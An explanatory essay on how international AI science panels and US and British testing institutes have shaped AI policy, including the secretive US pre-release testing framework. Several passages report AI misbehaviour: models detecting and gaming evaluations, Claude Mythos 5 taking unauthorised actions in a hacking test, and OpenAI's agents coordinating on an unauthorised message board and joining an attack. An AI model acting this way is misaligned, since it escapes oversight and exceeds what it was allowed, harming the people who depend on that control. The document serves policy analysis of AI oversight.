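The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 writers summarise existing research. The 2026 edition lists advisers nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. These advisers and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI give technical comments on the draft, but the writers decide which comments to use. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

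The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel covers more topics than the safety report, including jobs, education and human rights. It published its first findings in July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

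Neither body recommends policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. This division of labour is sensible because scientists can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but deciding how much economic growth a country should give up to prevent that is outside their expertise. Staying out of policy also makes it easier for rival governments to support the same document. The drawback is that a government can accept every finding and change nothing without rejecting any advice.

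The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. Their agreement on most of the main risks should therefore count for less than agreement between two separate groups of scientists. But both reports cite published research, which readers can check.

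### Which governments took part

No government endorsed the findings of the 2026 safety report, which states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Governments including China, India, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia gave a weaker form of support by nominating advisers, and British and Indian ministers also wrote forewords. The United States is not listed among them, although its Commerce Department took part in the 2025 edition. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version.

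In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

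Some supporters of the panel also had doubts about its independence. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee was too close to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements.

American opposition matters more than the lopsided vote suggests. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most other governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they can't build or inspect. Even if they accepted all the panel's advice about frontier models, they could still have little power over how companies develop them.

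### Two findings and what followed

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that testing models before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Four months later, the American government set up its own process for assessing models before release. The order that created the process doesn't mention the problem, though a good response to the warning would have explained how the process deals with models that behave differently when tested. The tests are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the warning influenced them.

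The UN panel reported in July that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch (UN News, 2026). A few days later, all 193 member states could discuss the report at a meeting in Geneva. Some participants found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear, according to Tanner and colleagues. The governments will meet again in May 2027. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but there is no public evidence that the panel prompted the agreement.

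Five months is a short time to judge a UN panel. Reports like these may also take effect slowly, as officials learn enough from them to recognise a danger when it arrives.

### The British and American testing institutes

Britain and the United States also employ their own scientists to test models, at institutes that both governments renamed in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, assess both foreign and American models, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

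When the institutes were renamed, their work narrowed and became more closely tied to national security, but both kept testing and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 more than a year later. CAISI also gained access to more companies. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

British government testing has had some effect on AI companies. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, partly because Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a government hacking test. But OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex even though Britain's AI Security Institute had got past the model's main safeguard. In both cases the company decided how to respond to the finding, and the institute has no power to stop a release.

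In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. This estimate should have mattered directly to American policy, because a lead of that size leaves room for a few weeks of government testing. In May, while the White House was preparing an order on such testing, David Sacks reportedly phoned President Trump to warn that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. No public evidence shows that anyone weighed this claim against CAISI's estimate.

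### How Claude Mythos Preview changed American policy

The order is still the best example of evidence about AI changing a government's policy. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed the hacking capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reports that concern about Mythos triggered it. The president's own party had accepted the technical point. In a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained that advanced models could find unknown flaws and exploit them with minimal human help.

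*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a process for models that may be unusually good at hacking.

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
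2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical systems such as power grids and banks.

All of this is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Competition shaped the details. According to CGTN, an early draft asked for up to 90 days of access, while technology companies wanted 14. After Sacks's call, the White House abruptly postponed the order and later settled on 30 days.

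Mythos prompted officials to act where the expert reports had not, probably because its results were easy to check. Testing can show whether a software flaw lets an attacker in, so officials did not have to trust Anthropic or agree on a theory of AI risk. The flaws also threatened banks, hospitals and the government's own networks. And the remedy was cheap and served American security, so officials faced less of a choice between safety and the rivalry with China than Sacks suggested.

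Mythos is therefore weaker evidence that independent science can change policy, because the decisive finding came from a company and concerned its own product. Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but their report had not led to a comparable American order. Perhaps officials needed a stronger demonstration, which the scientists could not have given them without access to an unreleased model.

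The order also covers only one of the dangers scientists have described, hacking, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei welcomes the order as a step but fears that such measures are at least a year behind the technology. He wants mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block a model that fails. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to obey such a law too, though it could probably afford the tests better than smaller rivals.

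The government can also act much faster and more forcefully. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit against four federal agencies, says that the directive led to a worldwide suspension of the models within 90 minutes. The directive relied on export-control powers that no administration had previously used to control access to an AI model. According to DW, it concerned access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

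The department withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as citing an evaluation of "diversion risks," the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them. Officials may have had good evidence for both decisions, but without seeing the evaluation, nobody else can tell whether the danger had fallen, Anthropic had added safeguards, or imposing the controls had been a mistake.

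### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use in testing or the starting date. According to Protect Democracy, the framework was not classified, but an official said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The government had shown the terms to a select group of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that most open-source developers were not among them.

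Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to lead (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour those companies and lead to regulatory capture, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

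The government released 132 pages of records that month in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

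According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House defends secrecy by arguing that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a good reason to hide the test questions. A detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had already seen.

But keeping the whole process secret also hides its mistakes. Suppose a test has a serious flaw that any one group of experts has a 30% chance of noticing. If ten groups examine the test independently, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is about 97%. The government could keep the questions secret and still get some of this benefit by publishing its methods, the threshold and how often the test gives wrong results.

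The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't rely on AI developers for money. They would make good technical reviewers, but they depend on the Defense Department, so they might be slow to criticise the agencies that sponsor them.

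Secret testing can also waste work elsewhere. Protect Democracy argues that people working on a problem, such as agents coordinating without permission, can't know whether the government's framework tests for it, so they may repeat the government's work or miss a gap it has found. The investigation of OpenAI's July escape was more open. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts. METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Any developer can now check whether its own agents might do the same.

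CAISI could have helped to fill this gap, because the Commerce Department chose it to lead unclassified evaluations. But the June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and CAISI's parent agency is only to be consulted. Tanner and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether the new process will use CAISI's testing or run alongside it. They also note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. If officials learn something important in that time, the order doesn't require them to tell the public.

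### What the climate panel does differently

The best-known scientific body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. It inspired the AI safety report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). IPCC reports and the AI safety report differ mainly in what governments do to the text.

| | Who writes it | What governments do | How often |
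|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Scientists whom governments and other organisations nominate | Approve the summary line by line | Every five to eight years, with special reports in between |
| AI safety report | Independent writers under a chair | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Yearly |
| UN panel on AI | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Receive the finished report | Yearly, with shorter briefs in between |

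For each major climate report, delegates from the IPCC's member governments meet the scientists and go through the summary sentence by sentence until they agree. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Once a government has approved a sentence, it can't easily dispute the finding in later negotiations, so oil exporters and threatened island states start from the same text.

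Approval also gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 2014, a draft summary included graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Delegates cut the graphs because they could have affected an argument about who should pay to reduce emissions. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Approving the summary of a scientific report does not oblige a government to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

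The approval process would be harder to use for AI, mainly because it is slow. The climate panel's last two full cycles ended more than eight years apart. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems would handle tasks three to eight times as long after one year, and more than 13,000 times as long after eight. Even the yearly safety report fell behind quickly, since Anthropic revealed Mythos two months after the report appeared.

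Short reports on single questions would be faster, and governments might be able to approve a two-page summary in a few days, but they would still have to agree on it. The United States opposed the UN panel before it had written anything, so it might refuse to take part, or use its approval to weaken any sentence that seemed to support regulation. The AI safety report went ahead without American support because no government had a veto, and being able to do so is probably worth more at present than having every government's approval. The climate panel also works mostly from public data, while companies hold much of the evidence about AI, and government approval would not make them release it.

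### Weighing science against other aims

An elected government can believe the scientists and still decide against caution. Voters also care about jobs, medicine, prices and defence, and scientists have no special authority to rank these. If a government concluded that faster AI development would save many lives in hospitals and accepted a small risk of disaster, it would be making a political judgement that voters could reward or punish. People in other countries would share the risk without a vote, which is one reason for international agreements.

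Governments' priorities for AI differ from those of other groups. The organisers of the Geneva meeting gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with too few doctors and no frontier developer has good reason to care more about getting useful AI than about controlling the most advanced models, and this doesn't mean it is ignoring the evidence on loss of control.

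The reasons a government gives for a decision help show whether it weighed a scientific finding or ignored it. If it weighed the finding, it should be able to describe it accurately, say which other aim outweighed it and by roughly how much, and say what new evidence would change the decision. A government that ignored the finding will usually leave it out, or deny it without offering better evidence. Officials can invent respectable reasons afterwards, so records from the time of the decision are better evidence.

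By this standard, the European Union did fairly well when it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. It kept the rules and gave a reason for the delay that others could check, the lack of finished technical standards. Because that reason is specific, critics can challenge it directly by arguing that companies helped delay the standards.

The United States voted against the UN panel before the panel had produced any evidence to weigh. Its delegate objected to the UN's role and referred to strategic competition. A government can reasonably prefer its own scientists to a UN body if it listens to them. The United States has good scientists, but CAISI's estimate of China's lag had no visible effect on the argument over the June order.

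The order is a mixed case. In it, the administration accepted that advanced models had created a new security problem, and set this beside the aim of faster innovation. The 30-day period, a compromise between 14 days and 90, is consistent with officials having weighed the two. But the administration has not published its reasons for choosing 30, such as how long the tests take or how much a longer wait would help China. It is therefore unclear whether the number came from an estimate of how long it takes to test a model properly, which would mean scientists had some influence, or whether officials simply picked a number that the companies would tolerate, which would mean competition decided it.
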